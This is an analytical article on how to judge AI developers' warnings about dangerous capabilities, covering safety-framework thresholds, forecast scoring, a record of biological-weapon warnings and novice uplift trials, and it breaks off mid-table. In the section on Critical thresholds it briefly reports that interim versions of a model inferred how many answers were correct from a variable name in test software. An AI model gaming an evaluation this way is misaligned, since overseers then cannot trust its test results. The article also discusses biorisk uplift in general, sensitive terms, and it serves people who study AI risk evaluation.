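# Judging repeated warnings that AI models are close to dangerous capabilities

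## What a dangerous-capability warning claims, and how it can be right or wrong

A dangerous-capability warning is a public statement that an AI model has an ability that could help cause severe harm, or that new models may soon have one. Most such warnings concern the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, carry out serious cyberattacks, or automate AI research. They come mainly from the companies that build the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from outside groups that test those models.

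The vocabulary of the warnings comes from policies that the companies wrote for themselves. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such a policy in 2023, and Anthropic published one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies had a policy by December 2025. Nine of these policies contained capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer's own rules call for stronger safeguards.

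### Capability thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity, and for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it meaningfully helps "novices" (people with a basic relevant technical background) create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole production cycle without a human. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and while it is still developing one that reaches Critical.

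Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Its threshold for automated AI research is closer to measurable. Anthropic will consider it reached if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. OpenAI's Critical level for the same ability requires either a superhuman research agent or a new generation of models in one fifth of the time it took in 2024. A doubling of pace could therefore meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's, so a warning that AI will soon "automate AI research" means little unless the speaker names the threshold.

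Google DeepMind, which published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The preceding version, which METR quoted, defined them as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". That qualification matters a good deal when judging whether a warning was correct.

### Early-warning evaluations

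Nobody can test directly whether a model helps novices make a weapon, so developers test for signs of it. Google DeepMind (2024) calls tests that show when a model is approaching a threshold "early warning evaluations", and committed to running them often enough to have notice before the model gets there. OpenAI first runs automated tests. It sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores at which a model *may* have reached a capability threshold. If the results leave doubt, it can add slower work such as expert probing or laboratory studies. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

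Developers set these triggers low on purpose. Safeguards take time to build, and OpenAI commits to start building them once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. Test results also tend to understate a model's abilities, because users later find better tools and techniques for drawing them out, and OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) add in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that dangerous abilities could arise unexpectedly, which is a reason to build a safety margin into the threshold. Better evidence also takes longer to gather. Anthropic (2026) supported an extensive laboratory trial of biological risk, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

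An evaluation with this kind of margin will sometimes trigger for a model that is still below the threshold, which does not mean the test is faulty. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in May 2025, a model could keep the lower safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. If the company could not place a model with confidence, it applied the stricter safeguards. In a precautionary activation like this, the developer has not found that the model crossed the threshold but cannot rule it out. Anthropic later described biology as a "zone of ambiguity", in which its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests do not show that the risk is high.

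### Four statements that sound alike

OpenAI's announcements about cybersecurity show that warnings containing the word "high" or "critical" can make very different claims. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported for Bloomberg in December 2025 that the company was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk, which is a forecast about coming models. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company "cannot rule out" Critical capability in its unreleased model Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated on 1 September that Astra meets the Critical threshold, and its *Safety overview* (2026) repeated the finding two days later, when the company released the model. A forecast of harm is a different claim from any of these. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage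 in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

| Statement | What settles it | What does not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| This model has crossed the threshold | Tests or trials of this model, with its safeguards off, at the level the threshold describes | Whether anyone has yet come to harm |
| We cannot rule out that it has crossed | Whether the evidence on that day left a real chance of crossing | A later finding that the model was below the threshold |
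| The next model may cross | Tests of the models that appear before the deadline | Tests of today's model |
| Harm may follow | Attacks, casualties or losses in which a model played a material part | Test scores |

"We cannot rule it out" is the hardest of these claims to prove wrong. OpenAI used the phrase about Astra in August and concluded 25 days later that the model had crossed the threshold. The August statement would have been just as true if further testing had put Astra below the threshold, because it described the state of the evidence rather than the model. A long record of such statements is more informative than a single one. If a developer used the phrase about twenty models and later found that one of them had crossed the threshold, readers would learn that the phrase meant about a 5% chance.

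The claim that Astra had reached the Critical level rests on what the model did in tests. Under the framework, a model is at Critical if it can find and exploit "zero-day" flaws, which the software's makers don't yet know about, in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and execute new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI reported that in expert-led assessments, Astra discovered unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. A skeptic could question whether two such successes amount to "many" systems, but that is a dispute about the capability, and more tests could resolve it.

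In the same announcement, OpenAI stated that its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for its predecessor, and the company at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. This safety claim is compatible with the capability claim because it concerns what people will manage to do with the model under restrictions, not what the model can do with the right tools and access. A year without a catastrophe would be consistent with a capable model behind good safeguards, a model that never had the ability, or a lack of attempts by competent attackers. A warning may also prompt precautions that prevent the harm.

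More things have to happen for a forecast of harm to come true than for a forecast of capability. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that a model will have some ability by next year and, if it does, a 5% chance that someone will obtain the model, get past the safeguards and succeed in an attack. The chance of harm by that route is 0.60 × 0.05, or 3%. Critics who cite the absence of attacks against this forecaster are testing the 3% estimate. That absence is only very weak evidence against the 60% estimate, because an attack would be unlikely even if the model had the ability.

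### What a warning must state before anyone can score it

No later event could disprove this invented but typical warning: "Our next models could soon give serious help to people who want to make biological weapons."

The sentence doesn't specify what would have to happen for it to be true. "Serious help" might mean that people finish more laboratory steps, finish them faster, or only make better plans, and "people" might be students or specialists. Help also needs a baseline, because a model might be much more useful than a search engine but only slightly more useful than last year's chatbot. OpenAI measures its High threshold in biology against the tools of 2021, while Anthropic, in its threshold for novel weapons, suggests comparing against a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.

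A warning that something will happen "soon" or "next" has no deadline, so the speaker can always say the time has not come yet. "Could" gives no probability, because it fits both a 1% chance and a 90% chance.

The sentence also doesn't specify who decides whether the event has happened. In practice, the party that gave the warning often decides. OpenAI's leadership has the final word on its thresholds, and Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on risk assessments. Outsiders have little to check these decisions against. Stelling and colleagues, who scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria, found that thresholds often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. They also found commitments so vague that it would be hard to tell whether a company had kept them.

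The policies also change. Anthropic lists nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Google DeepMind lists four since May 2024, the latest of which added a new type of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework too. A warning that refers to a threshold should therefore name the policy version, because otherwise the definition of the predicted event may change before the deadline.

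A warning that people could score might read: "We put the chance at 30% that, by 31 December 2027, a named outside laboratory will find in a randomised trial that novices with one of our models complete a set of harmless stand-in tasks at least twice as often as novices with internet access alone." Whoever issues the warning would also have to say how to score it if nobody runs the trial. The sensible rule is to void the forecast, because counting it as a failure would treat the missing trial as evidence that the model lacks the capability.

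### Hits, false alarms and misses

Once a warning has an event and a deadline, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Event happens by the deadline | Event does not happen by the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Hit | False alarm |
| No warning | Miss | Correct silence |

The false-alarm ratio is the number of false alarms divided by the total number of warnings. If a company issues ten warnings and the event follows two of them, the ratio is 8/10, or 80%. If a third event occurs without a warning, the company has missed one event in three. Both figures are necessary because a company that warned once, correctly, and then gave no warning before ten other events would have a false-alarm ratio of 0%.

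For a hit, the lead time is the interval between the warning and the event. If OpenAI's August statement counts as a warning and its September finding as the event, the lead time was twenty-five days. But Astra presumably had the ability before OpenAI reached that finding, so if the event is Astra gaining the ability, the lead time may have been zero.

The classifications in this table depend heavily on deadlines. A warning without a deadline can never become a false alarm. When a company renews the same twelve-month warning at every release, the periods overlap, so several entries may depend on a single outcome.

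### Calibration and the Brier score

Counting warnings as hits or false alarms ignores whether they gave the event a 20% or a 95% chance. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance has not clearly made a mistake if it does not happen. Over many forecasts, we can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 20% chance, about twenty of them will happen.

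The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, gives a number for any set of forecasts with known outcomes. For N forecasts it is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Suppose a forecaster gives three models chances of 70%, 20% and 40% of crossing a threshold by a set date, and only the 70% model crosses.

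| Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.29, and a third of that is about 0.097. Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

Squaring the gap may look like a technicality, but it makes honesty the best policy. Let a forecaster believe that an event has probability p and announce q. By the forecaster's own lights, the expected penalty is

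p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on the announcement, and the term before it is smallest when q equals p. For a forecaster whose true belief is 20%, the expected penalty is 0.16 for announcing 20%, 0.20 for announcing zero, and 0.65 for announcing 90%. If the penalty were the plain, unsquared gap, the same forecaster would expect 0.32 for announcing 20% and only 0.20 for announcing zero, and so would do better by hiding a real doubt. Developers already have reasons to shade a warning upward, to escape blame for a miss, or downward, to reassure customers, and a scoring rule should not give them another.

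The Brier score barely distinguishes a forecast of zero from a forecast of a small probability, which matters for catastrophes. If the true chance of an event is 2%, a forecaster who always says zero has an expected score of 0.0200, and one who says 2% has an expected score of 0.0196. It would take a very long record to tell them apart. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Like the Brier score, it rewards honest forecasts, but its penalty is infinite if an event the forecaster called impossible occurs.

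## The published record of warnings about biological weapons

The dated record of warnings about biological weapons begins on 25 July 2023, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that the models of the time could supply some of the specialist knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, but incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that within two to three years models would fill in the missing pieces and enable many more people to carry out a large-scale attack, unless suitable safeguards were in place.

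Unlike most later warnings, Amodei's gave a time frame, which ended in July 2026. It is still hard to score because he was describing what unrestrained models would be able to do, not predicting an attack, and he called the risk "substantial" without giving a probability.

### From "possible" to "on the cusp"

OpenAI's first entry in the record, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), came six months later and presented a test that could serve as a "tripwire", a signal to be cautious with a model and test it further. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. A random half of each group could use only the internet. The other half also had GPT-4, and the experts among them used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone completed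 written tasks on five stages of creating a biological threat, and graders scored the answers out of ten without knowing which had been written with AI help.

GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither difference was statistically significant, and a study of this size could have detected only very large effects. OpenAI tried using a score of eight as the threshold for concern, but acknowledged that it did not know how large a gain would be meaningful, so there was no agreed threshold. OpenAI said only that it "seems possible" that future models could give sizable benefits to malicious actors, which no later result could contradict.

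Thirteen months later, both companies gave much firmer warnings. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 under its lower safeguards, after judging the model well below its threshold for biological weapons. In the system card, the safety document that developers publish with a release, Anthropic said there was a "substantial probability" that its next model would need the stricter safeguards. The next day, OpenAI published its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), which covers an agent that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI rated the agent Medium because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Several tests indicated that the company's models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create such threats, which would count as High. OpenAI expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future".

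In April 2025 OpenAI repeated the warning almost word for word in its system card for o3 and o4-mini. It concluded that both models were still below the High threshold, though the test results were mixed. On a multiple-choice test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, both models scored above 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but below the 80% that experts achieved by consensus. On a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, only one configuration, o3 with web access and without refusals, beat the median expert, by 43% to 42%. OpenAI lowered o3's score three months later, after further work to exclude answers that the model could have looked up.

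The online copy of this card is dated 1 March 2024, which cannot be right, because OpenAI refers in it to the deep research card of February 2025. The copy also contains a section that OpenAI added in April 2026. Anyone who wants to check old warnings against later events should therefore keep archived copies.

OpenAI devoted an announcement to the warning on 18 June 2025. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) said the company expected "upcoming AI models" to reach the High level, while o3 remained below it. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding bioweapons development*, reported for Fortune that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected "some of the successors" of o3 to reach that level. This was the closest OpenAI came to giving a timeframe, but it sets no end date because o3 could have successors indefinitely.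 The company also conceded that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon.

### Activation without a finding

Anthropic's February warning was the first to be tested, when the company released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter safeguards on 22 May 2025. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) described these as "fresh precautions" against the risk that the model could help spread biological and nuclear threats. Anthropic said it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, although it had been able to rule this out for every earlier model. It had not determined that the model had crossed it, and it reserved the right to lift the protections if further work showed that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic later described biology as a "zone of ambiguity", so the question remains roughly as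 unsettled as it was on the day of release.

OpenAI took the same step on 17 July, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse, run code and carry out long tasks. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI would treat the model as High in biology and chemistry, although the company did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice.

OpenAI's own test results did not require this decision. ChatGPT agent scored no higher than earlier models on virology questions. It was better than its predecessors at finding errors in protocols but still fell short of the median expert, and on hands-on knowledge it scored below the experts' consensus. Some of the outside evidence was stronger. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risk, gave the agent ten very hard questions that required a thorough literature search. The agent answered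 four correctly, whereas o3 had averaged 1.5. Seven invited experts then spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it had the most potential to help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills and critical judgement, and that some of the model's errors could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. Much of this evidence concerned people more skilled than the novices OpenAI's threshold refers to.

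OpenAI's main argument was that recent gains might each look minor but could together carry a model across the threshold. This addresses a real problem, because a developer that compares each model only with the one before it, and finds every step too small to matter, will never declare a crossing however far its models have come. But the argument doesn't identify which model crosses the threshold, and it would have supported activation for o3 in April nearly as well. The date of an activation therefore depends partly on how much doubt a company will accept, as well as on what changed in the model.

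OpenAI also described the threshold differently in February and July. In February it wrote of helping novices "create known biological threats", and in July of helping a novice "create severe biological harm". The July threshold is harder to meet, because someone could produce a dangerous agent and still fail to hurt anyone with it. OpenAI introduced a new version of its Preparedness Framework between the two dates, so the forecast and its outcome fall under different rules.

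Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, defended the decision in a post that Fortune (2025) quoted. He called the risk "very real" but wrote that "we can't say for sure" that the model could enable a novice to cause severe harm, and that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". These statements are compatible because a modest probability of harm justifies extensive precautions if the harm is large enough. On 7 August, OpenAI applied the same classification to GPT-5's reasoning model in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and again acknowledged that the evidence was uncertain.

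Precaution also limits the help that legitimate users can get. OpenAI said in June that its models would give the general public high-level biological information but withhold details that a novice could misuse, including help with laboratory troubleshooting. If the models were below the threshold, biologists without special access would lose useful help for no benefit for as long as the classification lasted.

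### The 2026 classifications

A year after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI was also applying the High classification to its cheaper models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) treats all three models in the family as High in biology, including Luna, the fastest and least expensive. OpenAI also treated GPT-5.5 as High, and later GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which it tested on real laboratory protocols.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, gives the fullest recent account of the reasoning. OpenAI assumes that a novice's main obstacle is practical laboratory skill, especially the kind people learn by doing. It therefore runs four tests of that kind of knowledge and compares the results with indicative thresholds based on human experts' scores.

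| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI counts Astra as above the threshold on three of the four tests, after an adjustment shown in the last column. Astra often refuses dangerous questions, and a refusal doesn't show whether it knew the answer, so OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get an upper bound. On the multiple-choice test, this adds the equivalent of 16 correct answers out of 60 and moves Astra from well below the threshold to well above it. Without the adjustment, Astra is above the threshold on two tests. The upper bound is reasonable for a company that wants to avoid missing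 a dangerous ability, but it isn't an estimate of what the model can do.

OpenAI also suspects that two of the three tests Astra passed are saturated, meaning models now score too high on them to be told apart, and it may retire both tests. Progress has been slow on the test that Astra failed. Astra's adjusted score of 45% is close to the 43% that OpenAI first reported for o3 in April 2025, though the company tested the two models under different conditions.

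OpenAI concluded from these results that it should "precautionarily" treat Astra as High, and added that further studies of people working in laboratories "may ultimately change this conclusion". Fourteen months after the first activation, the company still described High as a provisional judgement. Earlier in the same card, however, OpenAI wrote that Astra "reaches" the High level in biology, in the same sentence that gives its finding of Critical capability in cybersecurity. Someone who read only that sentence would think OpenAI had found High capability in biology, rather than assumed it as a precaution.

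The newest models have the same rating. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, lists separate sets of tests for High and Critical biological capability. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as High, but omits the qualification that OpenAI attached to the rating in September. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, an outside group, tested several versions of Astra, the larger model, including one without biological safeguards. It found the model highly capable, with mixed changes from earlier models "rather than a distinct step change". That fits OpenAI's account of gradual accumulation, but it doesn't show whether the model has crossed the threshold, because SecureBio was comparing models with one another on benchmarks.

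### The next threshold

The next level in OpenAI's framework is Critical, which covers novel threats and full automation. In September, OpenAI judged that Astra did not need that classification. It had given the model and its variants four tests that involve predicting the results of laboratory experiments on proteins and viruses, and no score reached the indicative threshold. On one test, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 0.529. On two others, Astra's best scores were 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60 and 0.45 against 0.75.

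These numbers are less reassuring than they look. Three of the four tests were new, and OpenAI called the thresholds preliminary. It described three of the thresholds as difficult to set and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The older tests also had problems. On one that OpenAI is now retiring, Astra scored zero, while its predecessor had scored 7.6%. OpenAI also found that some interim versions of the model had inferred how many answers were correct from a variable name in the test software.

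OpenAI's assessment of Astra contains no warning comparable to "on the cusp" for the Critical level, and no estimate of when a model might reach it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it ruled out the need for its next level of safeguards. Anthropic's 2026 policy keeps a separate threshold for help with novel weapons.

### The warnings and what followed them

The table below lists the forecasts but not the later classifications. Each High rating OpenAI has given since July 2025 repeats a decision about the current model and is not a forecast about the next one. Counting each rating as a new warning would make the record look much longer than it is.

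| Date | Warning | Window | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July 2023 | Amodei: substantial risk that models fill in the missing pieces | Two to three years | Anthropic activates stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 after 22 months |
| 31 January 2024 | OpenAI: "seems possible" that future systems help malicious actors | None | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High after 17 months |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic: "substantial probability" that the next model needs stricter safeguards | Next model | Anthropic activates them for Claude Opus 4 after 87 days |
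| 25 February 2025 | OpenAI: "on the cusp", with models expected to cross | "In the near future" | OpenAI rates o3 below High in April, then treats ChatGPT agent as High after 142 days |
| April 2025 | OpenAI: same warning, repeated for o3 and o4-mini | "In the near future" | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High after three months |
| 18 June 2025 | OpenAI: expects "upcoming AI models" to reach High | None | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High after 29 days |

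None of the six contains a numerical probability, so their scores depend on the numbers readers assign to them. If Anthropic's February warning counts as a hit, reading "substantial probability" as 30% gives it a Brier score of 0.49, which is worse than the score for a coin-toss guess. Reading it as 80% gives it an excellent score of 0.04.

Anthropic's February warning forecast that its next model would need stricter safeguards. Under its policy, doubt about whether a model had reached the threshold was enough to require them, as it was for Opus 4. But on the day it released Opus 4, Anthropic also released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the lower safeguards, and the warning did not specify which one would count as "the next model". Opus 4 was the more capable of the two, so it seems fairer to count the warning as correct.

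OpenAI's February warning looks almost identical but predicted that models would *cross the threshold*, and an activation without definitive evidence doesn't establish that any model did. A strict judge would leave open this forecast, the June prediction that models would reach High, and Amodei's testimony. Both companies' activations came shortly before the period he had predicted, which shows that the developers took the possibility seriously by then, but neither company claimed at the time to have demonstrated the ability he described.

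The four OpenAI entries also depend on the same judgment about ChatGPT agent, so they are much closer to one test of OpenAI's foresight than to four.

The lead times since 2025 are short, between 29 and 142 days. This could mean that the warnings were well timed, but it could also mean that developers had already seen early results. OpenAI runs its biological evaluations while models are still in training, and it launched ChatGPT agent only 29 days after the June announcement. When it made that announcement, the company had very probably seen early results from the model or from something close to it. Such a notice is still useful to governments and other developers, but it is very little evidence of an ability to forecast.

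In every row, a developer's own classification decides whether the warning came true, and outside groups such as SecureBio supplied only evidence. The developer can therefore make its own forecast come true by classifying a model cautiously, or avoid an embarrassing miss by activating safeguards early. This caution is good for safety, but it makes the record less informative about the accuracy of the warnings.

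Precautionary activation also makes false alarms nearly impossible to observe. Once models have saturated the ordinary tests, further scores on those tests cannot show that a model is below the threshold. Anthropic has said it could remove the protections from Opus 4 if it concluded that the model was below the threshold, and OpenAI has named laboratory studies as evidence that could change its assessment. Between July 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI kept the High classification for each new flagship model.

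## Controlled trials of the ability that the biology warnings described

An uplift trial can test the ability behind these warnings without relying on a developer's judgement of its own model. Researchers give some people an AI model and others only ordinary tools, then compare what the two groups achieve on harmless stand-in tasks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two early laboratory trials from 2025, with eight and ten participants, neither of which showed a clear effect. Two larger studies followed in February 2026, one in a laboratory and one at computers, and their main results seem to contradict each other.

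### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. All participants first had four hours of training in how to use AI. They then worked without human guidance in a real laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025.

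The five tasks modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. Three of them (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus) made up the "core sequence". Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4 and o3, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from, and the team registered its main outcome in advance. The funders, who included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, advised on the design but had no authority over it.

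| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. For the core sequence, its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The cell-culture result for participants who attended regularly is statistically significant but only suggestive, because it excludes everyone who dropped out and is one of several comparisons.

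The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. It also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the team monitored. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This interval has the same upper limit as the one for the core sequence, but it applies to success on a single typical task rather than on all three core tasks.

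### What nine successes can establish

Only nine people completed the core sequence, so the interval is very wide. The internet group's success rate was 6.6%, and the interval is consistent with AI lowering that rate to below 2% or raising it to 17%. Three more successes in the AI group would have changed the ratio from 0.79 to 1.38.

The trial is still fairly good evidence against a dramatic effect and weak evidence against AI doubling the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Given nine successes in all, a split of four with AI and five without would occur about 25% of the time if AI made no difference, 11% of the time if it doubled the odds, and 4% of the time if it tripled them. Someone who had thought "no effect" and "doubled odds" equally likely should now give the doubling a probability of about 30%. If they had instead been comparing "no effect"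 with "tripled odds", the tripling would now have a probability of about 14%.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% with the internet and 40% with AI. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a companion survey in which superforecasters and specialists expected 12% and 27%. The tasks were much harder than these figures implied, which produced a floor effect. When nearly everyone fails, a test can't separate people who received useful help from people who didn't. At the rates the team observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial with a 90% chance of detecting a doubled success rate would need roughly 350 people in each group if 6.6% succeed without AI, but about 90 if 20% do.

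### The computer-based study

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. Ten had backgrounds such as English or philosophy and alternated between working with AI and with the internet alone. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically worked on one longer problem, with or without AI by random assignment. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI could consult several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

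AI multiplied novices' odds of answering correctly by 4.16, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Their accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI outscored the experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

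The exception was a long virology problem on which the internet-only group did slightly better, by 58% to 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that most of the advantage of using AI models disappeared because both groups had been given the published paper containing the key method and didn't have to find it. If so, much of the uplift elsewhere came from finding and digesting information. This explanation is tentative because the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models had refused to answer.

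This study was less tightly controlled than the laboratory trial. The ten participants who alternated did so in a fixed order, without randomisation, and everyone knew whether they had AI. A few people also found questions from two public tests online. These flaws make the exact size of the effect uncertain, but they are very unlikely to explain a gap this large on seven of eight task sets.

### Why both results can be right

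The difference in tasks can explain the difference in results. A correct answer completed most of the work in the computer-based study, but participants in the laboratory still had most of the work to do after getting one. Better models cannot explain the difference, because both studies used models from mid-2025, including several of the same ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a job has three stages and a novice has a 40% chance of getting through each. The chance of finishing is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. If AI raises the chance at one stage to 60% and doesn't affect the other two, the chance of finishing rises to 9.6%. The gain of 20 percentage points at one stage adds only about three points to the chance of finishing, a difference that a trial of 153 people would usually fail to detect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies,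 similarly concludes that uplift may be much larger for digital analysis than for physical work.

The contrast between the two studies is partly due to their different starting rates. In cell culture, AI users succeeded 13.5 percentage points more often than the internet group, which had a 55% success rate. In the computer-based study the gain was about 12 points, but it looks far larger as a ratio because the starting rate was only 5%. The effect in cell culture is still smaller when measured by odds ratio, at 1.8 compared with 4.16 in the computer-based study.

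Physical skill may not have been the main obstacle in the laboratory. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) used the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to re-examine a choice in the DNA task that people could make entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt at the task, only 29 used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original coding. People who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory, so good advice would not necessarily have brought everyone up to 41%. But the models had often given wrong advice,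 and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

Participants also got less out of the models than the models could offer. In the laboratory study, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Heavier use of AI did not predict success at cell culture. In the computer-based study, models alone often scored higher than novices using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% and the assisted novices scored 25%. Uplift could therefore grow as people learn to use the tools, even if the models stayed the same.

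The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has reported stronger effects. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus. That fits the computer-based results. The institute also found that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help, but this doesn't establish uplift unless we know how many would have succeeded without it. In the Boston trial, more than half of the people without AI succeeded at cell culture, which specialists had expected to be hard for beginners.

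That high success rate without AI supports the argument in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) that lack of laboratory experience is a weak defence, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. The argument may be right, but the companies' thresholds concern what a model adds, and a novice who can already do a task with the internet alone gains little from AI.

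### Trials with 2026 models

No finished laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to be public. Developers have run small trials on paper, which measure planning.

To evaluate Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates 16 hours each to write a complete plan for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked the plans for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

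| Group | Participants | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|
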